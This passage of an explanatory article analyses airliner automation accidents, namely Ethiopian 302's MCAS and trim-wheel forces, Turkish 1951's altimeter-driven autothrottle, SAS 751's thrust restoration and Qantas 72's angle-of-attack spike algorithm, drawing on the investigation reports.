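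Turning the trim wheel would not have been easy. The captain was pulling back to keep the nose up, which raised the elevator's rear edge. Air pressing down on the raised elevator tended to twist the tailplane's leading edge upwards, but to trim the nose up, the wheel had to drive that edge down. The pull needed to keep the aircraft flying therefore made the mistrim harder to correct. The stabilizer drifted slightly in the direction of this load, from 2.3 to 2.1 units, although AVweb called the cause unclear.

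For a given mistrim, the load grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so going from 250 to 340 knots multiplies it by (340/250)², or about 1.85. The load also grows with the mistrim, because a larger mistrim takes more elevator to hold. If we ignore friction and treat the relation as a simple proportion, the load at other combinations of airspeed and mistrim compares with that on Flight 302 as follows.

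| Remaining mistrim | 250 knots | 340 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5° | 30% | 56% |
| 2.7° | 54% | 100% |

The load on Flight 302 may have been higher than the reported speed of 340 knots implies. The Ethiopian investigators give that speed for the attempt to turn the trim wheel by hand, but they also report that the right-hand airspeed, which was correct, settled between 360 and 375 knots after the overspeed warning. At 365 knots, the load would be about 2.1 times the load at 250 knots.

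The investigators tested the manual trim wheel in a training simulator and on a Boeing rig built to reproduce its forces. They found it extremely difficult to complete even one turn at either 220 or 340 knots. The rig could not fully reproduce the accident conditions, since its hardest case was a mistrim of 1.5 degrees at 340 knots. They expected the wheel on Flight 302 to have been significantly harder to turn, and judged turning it to be beyond what the crew could reasonably do.

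They also concluded that the pull on the column, rather than the airspeed, had loaded the wheel. These causes are hard to separate, since holding the same mistrim at a higher speed puts more load on both the elevator and the screw. But the wheel was still extremely difficult to turn at 220 knots, where, by the square rule, the load should be only about 42 per cent of that at 340 knots. Slowing down would have helped the crew, but it might not have freed the wheel.

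Boeing gave the 737 NG a smaller trim wheel than earlier 737s had, and the MAX kept it. A smaller wheel gives the pilot less leverage. If the radius shrinks by a tenth, the same turning effect takes about 11 per cent more force.

Pilots of older 737s had a technique, known as the roller coaster, for turning a jammed or heavily loaded trim wheel. One pilot raises the nose, then relaxes the pull on the column. This reduces the elevator's load on the tail, and the other pilot turns the wheel as far as possible while the nose drops. They repeat the cycle until the aircraft is in trim. The MAX training manual kept the principle, advising that crews might need to relieve the air loads in extreme cases, but the Ethiopian investigators found no mention of high wheel forces in the manual or checklist that crews used in flight.

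The technique needs height, and Flight 302 was only about 3,000 feet above the airfield when the first officer tried the wheel. It had already been descending at up to 2,500 feet a minute when one pilot stopped pulling. At that rate, the aircraft would have lost nearly 1,700 feet during 40 seconds of turning the wheel, and the descents would have added speed. The captain would also have had to let the nose fall deliberately, after two nose-down commands and a ground-proximity warning.

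On the NG, one cutout switch cut automatic trim and the other cut the pilots' electric trim, so a pilot could in principle stop the automation and keep using the thumb switch. On the MAX, either switch cut both. The runaway-stabilizer procedure on the NG also called for using both switches, so pilots had not trained to use the option that the MAX removed, but the crew of Flight 302 needed it.

### Whether the aircraft was recoverable

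The Ethiopian report gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS and "its unrecoverable activation system". All the contributing factors it lists concern the aircraft's design or Boeing's analysis, training and advice.

The NTSB, which took part because the aircraft was American-made, agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but disputed the word "unrecoverable". In its comments on the draft, it argued that the aircraft would have remained controllable if the crew had reduced thrust manually and used the electric trim properly. It wanted the report to list both failures as causes and the airline's failure to prepare its crews as a contributing factor.

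The flight recorder data support the NTSB's position on electric trim. The captain's nine-second input stopped an MCAS command in progress and moved the stabilizer 1.9 degrees in the right direction. MCAS could not move the stabilizer while a pilot was pressing the trim switch, contrary to the Ethiopian analysis's claim that MCAS "denies trim authority". At the pilots' trim rate of 0.2 degrees a second, another 13.5 seconds of input would have removed a mistrim of 2.7 degrees. The crew would then have had five seconds to cut power to the trim motor before the next MCAS command.

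The motor still worked after the crew restored power. The two short trim inputs raised the stabilizer by about 0.2 degrees at roughly 367 knots, while the captain was pulling with about 100 pounds of force. A long press of the trim switch at that moment might well have saved the aircraft. The NTSB objected to Ethiopian findings that questioned whether the electric trim was working properly. Boeing had found no failure that matched the data. Boeing was not a neutral party, but the recorded stabilizer positions also suggest that the trim was working.

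It is less clear that the crew should have known to trim the aircraft before cutting power to the motor. In simulator sessions during the investigation, pilots found it instinctive to keep trimming until the column force eased, even though the input was longer than normal. But they were deliberately re-enacting the flight and knew what was wrong. After the Lion Air crash, Ethiopian Airlines asked Boeing for more information about MCAS, and the NTSB cites Boeing's reply of 3 December 2018 as proof that Boeing had given specific guidance. In the sentence the NTSB quotes, Boeing told crews to use the cutout switches under the existing procedure but did not tell them to trim first.

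The NTSB's point about thrust is also sound, but limited. The airspeed rose from 267 knots at the first MCAS command to 332 at the cutout, 38 seconds later. Because the load for a given mistrim grows with the square of airspeed, this increased it by about half. The crew did not need to understand why the automatic throttle had failed, because the stick-shaker procedure and the emergency directive both called for disengaging it. An "airspeed disagree" message should have prompted the same action, along with a reduction to 80 per cent fan speed while the flaps were out. The flight recorder was not set up to register that message. The NTSB and BEA infer from calculations and simulator tests that it appeared, but the pilots never mentioned it.

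Lower thrust would have reduced the force needed to hold the column back and given the pilots more time. It would not have removed the mistrim, and the tests at 220 knots make it doubtful that the pilots could have used the manual trim wheel even at a lower speed. Because the engines hang under the wings, reducing thrust also tends to lower the nose, so the pilots would briefly have had to pull harder. The NTSB's case therefore rests much more on the electric trim than on the throttles.

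The BEA accepts the Ethiopian analysis of MCAS but objects that the report does not explain what the crew did, particularly before MCAS first activated. Data from the flight recorders support the BEA's list of departures from procedure, which includes insisting on using the autopilot and failing to disconnect the automatic throttle. These departures left the aircraft fast, low and already descending when the first MCAS command came, though they did not cause the false reading or the MCAS commands. The BEA thinks that the first officer was overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started, and that his inexperience may explain why. It wanted the investigators to look for reasons in the airline's training, which would have been useful whatever they concluded about Boeing.

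Investigators also disagree about what broke the sensor. The Ethiopian investigators blame an electrical fault, dating from the aircraft's production, that cut power to the sensor's heater. The NTSB (2023) says that an object, most likely a bird, knocked off the vane. An anti-ice warning four seconds after the first false reading fits either account because, according to the BEA, such an impact would also break the heater's wires. But the sensor's manufacturer found that the recorded angles matched earlier bird strikes and did not match any internal failure. The Ethiopian search of the runway found no bird remains, but this is weak evidence against a bird strike because the search took place eight days later and did not cover the area the aircraft was flying over when the readings diverged.

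The aircraft was closer to unrecoverable after the crew cut power to the trim motor than while MCAS was active. Before the cutout, the captain could still have corrected all of the mistrim with the thumb switch on his control wheel. Afterwards, the crew could move the stabilizer only with the manual trim wheel, which the first officer could not turn, and the captain also needed his help on the control column. Cutting the power had worked on Lion Air 043, the flight before the Lion Air crash, but it depended on the crew first removing most of the mistrim and keeping the speed low enough to correct the rest with the wheel. The FAA's later review concluded that designers must not let safe flight after a foreseeable stabilizer failure depend on how promptly the crew carries out a procedure.

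## Turkish Airlines 1951 and Scandinavian Airlines 751: automatic throttles that undid the pilots' settings

An autothrottle uses a motor to move an airliner's thrust levers and hold a chosen speed or thrust. Pilots can override it by pushing the levers, but in some modes it moves the levers back when the pilots let go. This happened on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in February 2009, killing nine people. On Scandinavian Airlines Flight 751, which crash-landed in Sweden in December 1991, a related system advanced the levers while both engines were failing. Neither the pilots nor their airline knew the system existed.

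### One altimeter for the autothrottle, another for the autopilot

Flight 1951 was a Boeing 737-800, a version of the 737 NG, with 135 people on board. The first officer, who was new to the airline, was flying under the captain's instruction, and a third pilot was observing as a safety pilot. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to a radio altimeter, an instrument that measures height above the ground by timing the echo of a radio signal.

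The aircraft had two independent radio altimeters. The left one supplied the captain's display and the autothrottle, while the right one supplied the first officer's display and the right autopilot, which was engaged. During the approach, the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet.

The autothrottle would have switched to the right altimeter only if the left one had marked its own reading as unusable. But the left altimeter's computer accepted readings down to −20 feet, so it marked −8 feet as normal. The autothrottle did not compare the two readings, so the correct height from the right altimeter had no effect on the thrust.

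The preference for the left side dated from the original 737, whose designers gave priority to the captain's instruments. In 2006, Boeing had begun delivering new aircraft with a comparison function, which allowed the autothrottle to close the levers for landing only if the two heights differed by no more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, had an autothrottle from a different manufacturer and could not use this function. Tests after the accident showed that the comparison did not always prevent the fault.

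Investigators never established why the altimeter gave a false height. Its manufacturer suggested that the signal had passed from the transmitting antenna to the receiving antenna without travelling to the ground and back. The Dutch Safety Board accepted that this could in theory produce a reading of −8 feet, but could not reproduce it reliably.

### Why the thrust levers closed

Just before touchdown, the autothrottle on a 737 normally enters a mode called "retard flare", which moves the thrust levers to idle. It does so when four conditions are met:

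- the radio height is below 27 feet
- the flaps are extended by more than 12.5 degrees
- the autothrottle is in a mode that controls speed
- the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor in the process of capturing one.

The false height satisfied the first condition, and the crew had already extended the flaps to position 15, but the aircraft was still holding 2,000 feet. When the crew selected a descent at 1,400 feet a minute, the autothrottle should have started controlling the speed. Instead, it entered retard flare and closed the thrust levers.

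The word "RETARD" appeared at the top of both pilots' displays. The autothrottle used this word for two modes. One was an ordinary descent mode, in which it reduces thrust so that the aircraft can lose height, and the other belonged only in the last few feet before landing. The display did not distinguish between them.

### Seventy-five normal seconds

Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway only 5.5 nautical miles from its threshold, at 2,000 feet. This left it about 170 feet above the glide path, the sloping radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The crew had to descend steeply and slow down at the same time, which required little thrust, so for about 75 seconds the pilots would have expected the thrust levers to be closed.

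The pilots knew something was wrong with an altimeter. False landing gear warnings had sounded several times, and shortly after the thrust levers closed, the safety pilot mentioned a radio altimeter failure, which the captain acknowledged. But the pilots' documentation indicated that the right autopilot worked with the right altimeter, and no manual used in flight explained that the autothrottle still depended on the left one. A pilot could reasonably conclude that a fault in the left altimeter would not affect an approach flown with the right autopilot.

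The aircraft reached the glide path at about 1,300 feet. The autopilot, using the correct height, held it there, but the automatic throttle supplied too little thrust to do so safely. Lift at a given angle of attack is proportional to the square of airspeed, so it fell by about 45 per cent as the aircraft slowed from the selected 144 knots to an eventual 107 knots. The autopilot raised the nose to make up the difference, which increased the angle of attack and brought the wing closer to a stall.

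The speed fell below 144 knots at about 750 feet, 24 seconds before the stall warning. The display indicated this in several ways, including a flashing box around the airspeed at 126 knots. The pilots were by then working through a landing checklist that they should have completed earlier. They moved the speed brake lever in and out of position several times because the altimeter fault had also triggered conflicting speed brake lights. The captain then asked the safety pilot to warn the cabin crew of the landing, which distracted the person who was supposed to notice what the other two had missed.

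The airline's rules required the captain to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet if the aircraft was not ready to land. At that height, the flaps were not fully set, the thrust was too low, the speed was too high and the checklist was incomplete. Abandoning the approach would have removed the danger even if nobody had diagnosed the altimeter fault. But the Dutch Safety Board cites research showing that crews often continue such approaches because they judge whether they can still land, rather than checking each formal criterion.

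### The nine seconds after the stall warning

The stick shaker started at about 460 feet. The table gives the sequence the Dutch investigators reconstructed from the recorders. Some intervals are approximate.

| Seconds after the warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | A pilot, probably the first officer, pushes the thrust levers slightly more than halfway forward |
| 2 | The captain calls that he is taking control |
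| 2–3 | The autothrottle returns the levers to idle |
| 3 | A pilot disconnects the autothrottle |
| 4–6 | A pilot disconnects the autopilot |
| 9 | A pilot pushes the levers fully forward, at about 350 feet |
| Just under 13 | The engines reach full thrust |
| About 15 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The first officer responded quickly and correctly by pushing the levers forward. The autothrottle let him move them, but the push did not cancel its command for idle thrust. When the captain took over, the first officer probably let go, and the autothrottle moved the levers back to idle within about a second. Unlike MCAS, it did not pause before acting again.

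The pilots could have overridden the autothrottle by holding the thrust levers forward. They could also have pressed the go-around button or disconnected the autothrottle with a button on the thrust levers. Boeing's procedure for an approaching stall called for full thrust but did not tell pilots to disconnect the autothrottle first. The Dutch Safety Board found the procedure unclear on this point and thought it gave too little attention to an autothrottle mode that could reduce thrust again.

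The autothrottle was engaged for only about three of the nine seconds. For most of the remaining time, the levers stayed at idle because nobody pushed them. The captain may have assumed that the first officer had already applied thrust, since the first officer had begun to do so, but the recorder data are not enough to confirm this. Investigators also could not determine whether the captain had his hand on the levers. He had apparently last trained in recovery from an approaching stall when he qualified on the 737, about thirteen years earlier.

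Lacagnina (2010), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, calls the pilots' reactions to the stall warning "uncoordinated and incorrect". That describes the recovery as a whole, but the first officer's own response was immediate and mostly correct. Simulator tests showed that the aircraft could have recovered if the crew had applied and kept full thrust as soon as the warning started. By the time they did so, the aircraft had stalled 400 to 450 feet above the ground, and Boeing's test flights indicated that recovery from a full stall takes 500 to 800 feet.

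### What Boeing knew about the altimeters

Turkish Airlines had reported problems with these radio altimeters since 2001. It replaced antennas and installed gaskets to keep out moisture, but the false height readings continued. Other airlines had the same trouble and also treated it as a maintenance problem rather than a threat to safety.

Boeing had considered the effect on the autothrottle. In 2004, its Safety Review Board discussed two flights on which retard flare had activated at 2,100 and 1,200 feet after negative altimeter readings. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that there was no safety problem. It thought that such a fault was very unlikely below 500 feet and that pilots had enough warnings to intervene in time.

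Some evidence supported Boeing's confidence. The accident aircraft's recorder showed that retard flare had activated wrongly on two earlier flights, both of which ended safely. But Boeing could learn little about such faults from the reports it received. Neither crew had written the fault in the aircraft's technical log, because it could not be reproduced on the ground or had not returned on the next flight. The aircraft's data contained 148 false radio heights over ten months and 1,143 flights, and pilots had reported only a few of them.

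The way Boeing and the regulators calculated risk made the problem look even smaller. Boeing received two reports of false retard flare in 2008, when aircraft of this generation flew almost eight million hours. That is about one report for every four million flight hours. But the fault could close the throttles prematurely only during an approach. If an approach takes five minutes of a three-hour flight, approaches make up one thirty-sixth of flying time, and the rate becomes one report for every 111,000 hours of approaches. The five-minute figure is only illustrative, but it shows why the Dutch Safety Board suggested calculating such risks from the time an aircraft is exposed to them.

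In 2004 Boeing had also added a warning to a guide that crews and mechanics use before departure. If a radio altimeter was not working, crews were not to use the autopilot or autothrottle associated with it for the approach and landing. Boeing gave pilots no equivalent instruction for an altimeter that failed in flight. When the Dutch investigators asked about this after the accident, Boeing replied that an aircraft should not depart without a backup, but that a crew whose altimeter failed in flight still had one. It also argued that a checklist must start from a failure that pilots can readily identify, and this fault triggered no failure alert.

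The argument about the backup does not fit this accident, because the right altimeter was working but the autothrottle did not use it. Boeing's objection to a checklist is stronger, since a crew cannot follow a procedure for a fault they have not recognised. But it does not explain why Boeing did not tell pilots about the connection between the left altimeter and the autothrottle. The Dutch investigators thought a bulletin in 2004 would have been the normal way to do this, and Boeing could not tell them why it had not issued one.

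### Sidney Dekker's study and the dispute over responsibility

The Dutch investigators commissioned a separate study of the crew from Sidney Dekker, a human factors researcher. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, Dekker (2009) treated the accident as an "automation surprise", in which an automated system does something its operators do not expect and cannot readily explain. He devoted a chapter to pilots' training and their "buggy mental models", or mistaken ideas of how the automation works. He also examined what the aircraft's manuals said about the autothrottle.

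The official report adopted part of this account. It used the term "automation surprise" and found that the crew could not have known how the altimeter fault affected the thrust. The draft had a separate passage on human factors, but the final version moved parts of it into other chapters. The report's main conclusion lists the false height reading and the closed throttles, then the crew's failure to abandon the approach, notice the falling speed and recover correctly.

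The Dutch Safety Board published Dekker's full study in 2020, ten years after its own report. By then, the dispute mattered more because, with MCAS, Boeing had again made a powerful automatic function depend on one sensor without telling pilots.

In the original investigation, Boeing argued that the pilots had adequate warnings and could have landed safely. The American certification rules partly support this argument, because they allow one system's failure to affect another if the crew receives a timely, clear warning and can act on it. The Dutch investigators agreed that the airspeed indications and stick shaker had met this standard, although none of these warnings showed that the altimeter was faulty. They still recommended that Boeing and the regulators consider an audible low-speed warning.

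Boeing and the NTSB took part in the Dutch investigation and commented on the draft. Soon after the crash, on 2 March 2009, Boeing's Safety Review Board changed the company's earlier assessment and concluded that the altimeter fault was a safety issue. Later that month, Boeing told airlines about the fault and advised crews to monitor their speed, attitude and autothrottle mode carefully. This advice was sound, but it again relied mainly on pilots' attention to protect against the autothrottle's response to a bad reading.

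The pilots missed indications of falling speed for about 24 seconds, and the captain should already have abandoned the approach. A crew that had handled the approach better would have survived, but the design would still have let one undetected error reduce thrust to idle at 2,000 feet, and the manuals would still have given pilots no way to anticipate it.

### Scandinavian 751: more thrust for damaged engines

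The faulty altimeter on Flight 1951 falsely indicated that the plane was touching down. On Scandinavian Airlines Flight 751, the engines were actually malfunctioning, but the automatic response was wrong for that type of malfunction.

The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas MD-81, took off from Stockholm on 27 December 1991 with clear ice that de-icing had not removed from its wings. As it left the ground, ice broke off and entered the two engines at the rear of the fuselage. According to the Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993), the ice damaged the fans of both engines and caused the engines to surge. In a surge, the airflow through an engine's compressor breaks down, often with loud bangs and violent jolts. Reducing thrust eases the load on the compressor and can let the airflow recover.

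The right engine first surged 25 seconds after the captain began to raise the nose for take-off. At the same moment, the throttle control switched to an automatic mode that increased the throttle setting as the aircraft climbed. The instrument panel showed the change only discreetly, and the pilots did not notice it. The throttle levers began to advance ten seconds later.

A function called Automatic Thrust Restoration caused this. Such systems protect aircraft that climb at reduced thrust, for example to limit noise near an airport. If one engine loses power, the remaining thrust may be too low for a safe climb, so the system increases it automatically. A surging engine also loses thrust, and the mode changed just as the first surge began, which suggests that the system responded as it would have to an ordinary engine failure. Extra thrust would have helped if one engine had been healthy,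 but ice had damaged both, and the extra thrust put more load on their compressors.

The captain noticed that the right engine was malfunctioning and throttled it back 43 seconds after he had begun to raise the nose. The levers had already been advancing for eight seconds. He made only a small reduction, and the surging continued. The engine pressure ratio, a measure of thrust that compares the pressure leaving the engine with the pressure entering it, fell from 1.904 to 1.870, or by less than 2 per cent.

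The captain later said that vibration and rapidly changing digits made the engine instruments hard to read. The airline had not trained its pilots to identify and correct surges. Fear of Landing's *The Christmas Miracle*, a later account of the flight, adds that he may have been thinking of a British accident in which the crew shut down the wrong engine. After that crash, pilots had been warned against acting in haste.

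The right engine failed 76 seconds after the start of rotation, and the left engine failed two seconds later, when the aircraft was at about 3,200 feet and in cloud. The captain glided down and, when he could see the ground, chose a field ahead. Trees tore off most of the right wing, and the fuselage broke into three pieces, but everyone on board survived.

The Board of Accident Investigation blamed the accident on the airline's inadequate procedures for removing clear ice. It listed the thrust increase by Automatic Thrust Restoration only as a contributing cause, alongside the pilots' lack of training in engine surges. The system did not cause the initial damage, and the captain never made the large reduction in thrust that might have shown whether the right engine could recover.

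The system probably mattered most for the left engine. The pilots left that engine's throttle alone because they did not realise the engine was surging, and they believed the throttle would stay where they had set it. The first recorded surge came 29 seconds after the levers began to advance, and the engine stopped producing thrust 14 seconds later. Ice had already damaged the engine, so this sequence does not prove that the extra thrust caused the surge.

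## Qantas 72: nose-down commands from false angle-of-attack data

On 7 October 2008, the nose of Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, suddenly dropped over the Indian Ocean. The captain pulled back on his sidestick almost at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. Its computers were acting on a false angle of attack, and their stall protection took priority over his stick. The pilots of Turkish Airlines 1951, by contrast, could have kept the engines at high thrust by holding the levers forward.

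### Airbus control laws

The A330's sidestick sends an electrical signal to flight control computers, which move the elevators through hydraulic actuators. There is no mechanical link between the stick and the elevators. Three primary and two secondary computers share this work. One primary computer acts as master and calculates the commands for every control surface, and another takes over if the master develops a fault.

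How the computers treat the stick depends on which control law is active. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, or ATSB, which investigated the flight, describes three levels:

- In normal law, a pull on the stick is a request for the nose to rise, and the computers work out how far to move the elevators. They also apply envelope protection. If the angle of attack they are using exceeds a threshold, they lower the nose, even if the pilot is pulling back.
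- In alternate law, which follows certain failures, the computers drop some protections, including the one against a high angle of attack.
- In direct law, which follows further failures, the elevators move in proportion to the stick and there is no envelope protection.

The computers leave more to the pilot when data or equipment are less reliable, but they can change control laws only in response to a failure they have detected.

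The autopilot is separate from the flight control computers and sends them requests. Disconnecting it stops those requests but leaves the control law and its protections active. On Qantas 72, the autopilot had been off for almost a minute when the computers first pushed the nose down.

### Two minutes of warnings

The A330 has three air data inertial reference units. Each receives an angle of attack from its own sensor and supplies flight data to the aircraft's computers. At 04:40:26 UTC, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth, the first unit began sending intermittent false values, or spikes. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected itself, and the captain began flying manually.

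The first recorded spike in angle of attack came at 04:40:34, when the value went from 2.1 degrees to 50.6 and back to 2.1 in three successive one-second samples. On an A330, the angle normally stays between 1 and 10 degrees throughout a flight.

Over the next two minutes, the crew heard at least ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings, all cut short as the false values came and went. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings fluctuated, so he flew by the other instruments, which remained steady. He engaged the second autopilot for 15 seconds, then disconnected it, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed required. None of the messages on the crew's display indicated a problem with the flight controls.

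### The two pitch-downs

The nose dropped at 04:42:27. The captain pulled back about a second later, and the ATSB considered his input moderate and appropriate. The aircraft fell about 150 feet before it began to respond, then recovered normally. The same thing happened, less violently, 2 minutes and 41 seconds later.

| | First pitch-down | Second pitch-down |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest nose-down elevator | 10.3° | 5.4° |
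| Lowest nose attitude | 8.4° down | 3.5° down |
| Lowest vertical acceleration | −0.80 g | +0.20 g |
| Height lost | 690 feet in 23 seconds | 400 feet in 15 seconds |
| Time for which the stick had no influence on pitch | about 1.8 seconds | about 2.8 seconds |

In level flight the vertical acceleration is 1 g. A negative value means the aircraft is accelerating downwards faster than a falling object, so anyone not wearing a seat belt hits the ceiling. The first nose-down command lasted less than two seconds. According to the ATSB's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew, and 12 of these people were seriously injured. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened.

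The times in the table's last row come from Airbus's simulations. During those periods, the captain's pull on the stick did not reduce the nose-down command. The stick worked again once the angle of attack used by the computers fell below the threshold.

On Qantas 72, a new series of spikes in the angle-of-attack data caused the second pitch-down, which would have happened whatever the captain had done with the stick. With MCAS, by contrast, the countdown to the next command started when the pilot stopped correcting.

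### How the spikes got through

Two functions produced the nose-down commands. The protection against a high angle of attack could add about 4 degrees of elevator movement in the flight's conditions. The other function, which counters the A330's tendency to pitch up at high speed and high angle of attack, could add 6 degrees. Together they account for the 10 degrees of elevator movement in the first pitch-down.

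Both relied on a single angle of attack that the computers calculated from the three units. The usual way to combine three values is to take the median, or middle one, which a single wrong value can't shift very far. Airbus did this for most flight data, but not for angle of attack, because of where the sensors were. The first was on the left of the fuselage, and the second and third were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same way and outvote the left one. (Sensors that agree on a false value are the subject of the next case, Lufthansa 1829.)

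Airbus therefore used the average of the first two values, with other checks to keep errors out:

1. Twenty-five times a second, the computers compared each of the three values with the median. If one differed by more than a set amount for over a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. If the three values agreed, the computers averaged the first and second and limited how fast the result could change.
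3. If the first or second value differed too much from the median, the computers stopped using current values and held the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the hold ended, they took a fresh average of the first and second values. For this one sample they neither limited the change nor checked whether the values agreed with the third.
5. They then returned to the normal average, with its limit on the rate of change.

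These checks worked against most errors. If a value jumped and stayed wrong, the computers rejected the unit after one second, before the hold ended. A single short spike was over by the time they took a fresh average. But two short spikes could get through if the second was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began.

The following sequence uses the ATSB's values for the first pitch-down, when the true angle of attack was 2.3 degrees and the spike was 50.6 degrees. The length of the first spike and the exact start of the second are invented for illustration.

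| Time in seconds | First value | Second and third values | Value the computers use | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | The first spike starts the hold |
| 0.2 | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | The spike ends and the hold continues |
| 1.1 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° | A second spike begins during the hold |
| 1.2 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26.45° | The hold ends and the computers average the spike with the true value |
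| 1.6 | 2.3° | 2.3° | falling from 26.45° | The second spike ends |
| 3.0 | 2.3° | 2.3° | below the threshold | The nose-down command ends |

At 1.2 seconds, the average is (50.6 + 2.3) / 2 = 26.45 degrees. The median would still have been 2.3.

Airbus's simulations reproduced the recorded elevator movement when the second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds beyond the end of the hold. The limit on the rate of change then prolonged the nose-down command by roughly another 1.4 seconds. Airbus had included the limit to keep sudden errors out of the calculation, but it also slowed the return to the true value after an error got in.

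The timing had to be precise. In this example, a second spike that ended at 1.15 seconds would have had no effect, while one that began at 1.25 seconds would have started another hold. This helps explain why the unit sent false values for two minutes before the nose first dropped. The aircraft's recorders recorded more than 40 angle-of-attack spikes during the flight, but they sampled the angle only about once a second, so there were probably many more.

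A larger spike could have produced a weaker nose-down command. If the calculated angle had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to alternate law, which has no high angle-of-attack protection. With a true angle of 2.3 degrees, that would have required a spike above 57.7 degrees.

### Why the backup computers did not prevent it

Each primary computer has two channels that make the same calculations independently, one to issue commands and the other to check them. The channels read incoming data at slightly different times, so during the first pitch-down they briefly calculated different elevator positions. The computer recorded a fault and handed elevator control to another computer.

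The second computer had the same algorithm and received the same spikes. Comparing the two channels could reveal a broken processor or a coding mistake in one of them, but the error was in the specification both followed. The channels disagreed only because of their timing.

During the second pitch-down, the computer that had taken over the elevators recorded the same fault. Master status passed to the third primary computer, which also failed its check, and then back to the first computer. Because of its earlier fault, the first computer could no longer be master in normal law, so the system switched to alternate law and lost high angle-of-attack protection. Simulations suggest that the switch happened during the second pitch-down, which would explain why the elevators moved only about half as far as in the first pitch-down.

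The faults had also stopped the automatic trim, so the captain trimmed by hand. The crew did not know whether the nose would drop again. They diverted to Learmonth, about 150 kilometres away, and landed there 47 minutes after the second pitch-down.

The crew could have stopped the spikes by switching off the air data part of the first unit. No message prompting this appeared until 05:13, 28 minutes after the second pitch-down, when a caution about the unit's air data was displayed for an unknown length of time. The unit had marked most of the false air data as valid, and its air-data fault light would not have come on. Before the second pitch-down, the crew had received only a warning about the inertial part, which measures the aircraft's attitude and movement, and followed the displayed instruction to use another unit for the captain's attitude and heading. The flight control computers continued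 to use the first unit's angle of attack. Later, on advice from the airline's maintenance staff, the crew switched off one of the flight control computers, but this did not stop the warnings.

### A fix that introduced the fault

Airbus had originally planned to use the A320's algorithm, which had no 1.2-second hold. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, the two sensors on the right were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct one on the left. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm for the A330 and A340, which share most of their systems, and added the hold.

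The hold could not be made longer because Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the computers could safely rely on an old value while the aircraft was manoeuvring. To prevent them from using old data indefinitely, the design made them accept a new sample, unchecked, after each hold before they could start another.

Airbus assessed and tested the new version. Its safety analysis had already identified the danger that a false angle of attack could cause a nose-down command "that cannot be counteracted by the crew", and had rated it "hazardous". Boeing's rating for MCAS was one level lower, and Boeing had expected pilots to counter an unwanted command.

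The analysis found that this could happen only if two units sent false data at the same time. Airbus calculated that the probability was below one in a billion per flight hour. It also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them. Airbus knew that angle-of-attack spikes occurred on many flights, but in its experience any one flight had very few. The unit's manufacturer had not identified a failure that produced repeated spikes marked as valid.

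The ATSB reviewed a sample of design guides and checklists and found none that specifically mentioned repeated spikes, and it did not find that Airbus had neglected an established check. The common methods of safety analysis either trace the effects of a failure or look for the causes of a hazard. Both depend on an engineer thinking of the right combination, which in this case included two errors and the time between them. Regulators were unlikely to find it either. Europe's aviation regulator told the ATSB that a certifying authority would not generally look closely at a design change of this kind.

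### How rare the failure was

Qantas 72 was the only known case of this fault affecting an aircraft's flight path in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million hours. The certification guidance allowed up to 10 per 100 million hours for a hazardous failure, so the ATSB considered the design to be within the acceptable range.

Airbus had set a stricter target of fewer than one such event per billion flight hours. The observed rate is about 36 times higher, although a single event gives only a rough estimate. The calculation used to show that the design met the target covered simultaneous false data from two units, and could not include a cause that nobody had identified.

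The ATSB also thought a worse outcome was very unlikely. Below 500 feet, the high angle-of-attack protection acts only if the reading stays high for two seconds, and the computers reject a faulty unit after one second. The other mechanism works only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude even when the pilots did nothing.

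Investigators never established what triggered the spikes. The unit had probably attached the label for one kind of data to the value of another, so the computers received some other measurement labeled as angle of attack. The same failure occurred on two other Qantas flights, in 2006 and December 2008, without affecting the flight controls.

A high-energy particle from the atmosphere may have triggered the fault. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2009), an interim report, explains that such a particle can change a 1 to a 0 in a circuit without damaging it, and that turning the power off and on clears the error. The faulty unit worked normally after a restart, and tests found nothing wrong with it. But other temporary faults would leave the same evidence, and the final report did not conclude that a particle was the trigger.

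### Airbus's remedies

Eight days after the accident, Airbus first gave crews a procedure for disconnecting the source of the false data. If the inertial fault warning appeared, pilots were to switch off both the air data and inertial parts of the unit. In December 2008, another Qantas crew used the procedure and shut down the air data part 28 seconds after the spikes began. The inertial part did not shut down, so Airbus added a further step.

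The redesigned software made the computers less dependent on the crew's response. According to the ATSB's safety action record, *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added checks on whether the three values agreed. The computers still average the first two values, but they also check each one for oscillation and reject a faulty unit's air data for the rest of the flight. Qantas had an interim version on its A330s by November 2009. By the end of 2011, regulators had approved later versions for all but one of the A330 and A340 models.

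Airbus did not change the rule that envelope protection overrides the pilot's stick. If the new checks miss an error and the calculated angle of attack is high enough, pulling back on the stick will again have no effect until the calculated angle falls or the computers switch to another control law.

### JetBlue 1230: a fault in the computer

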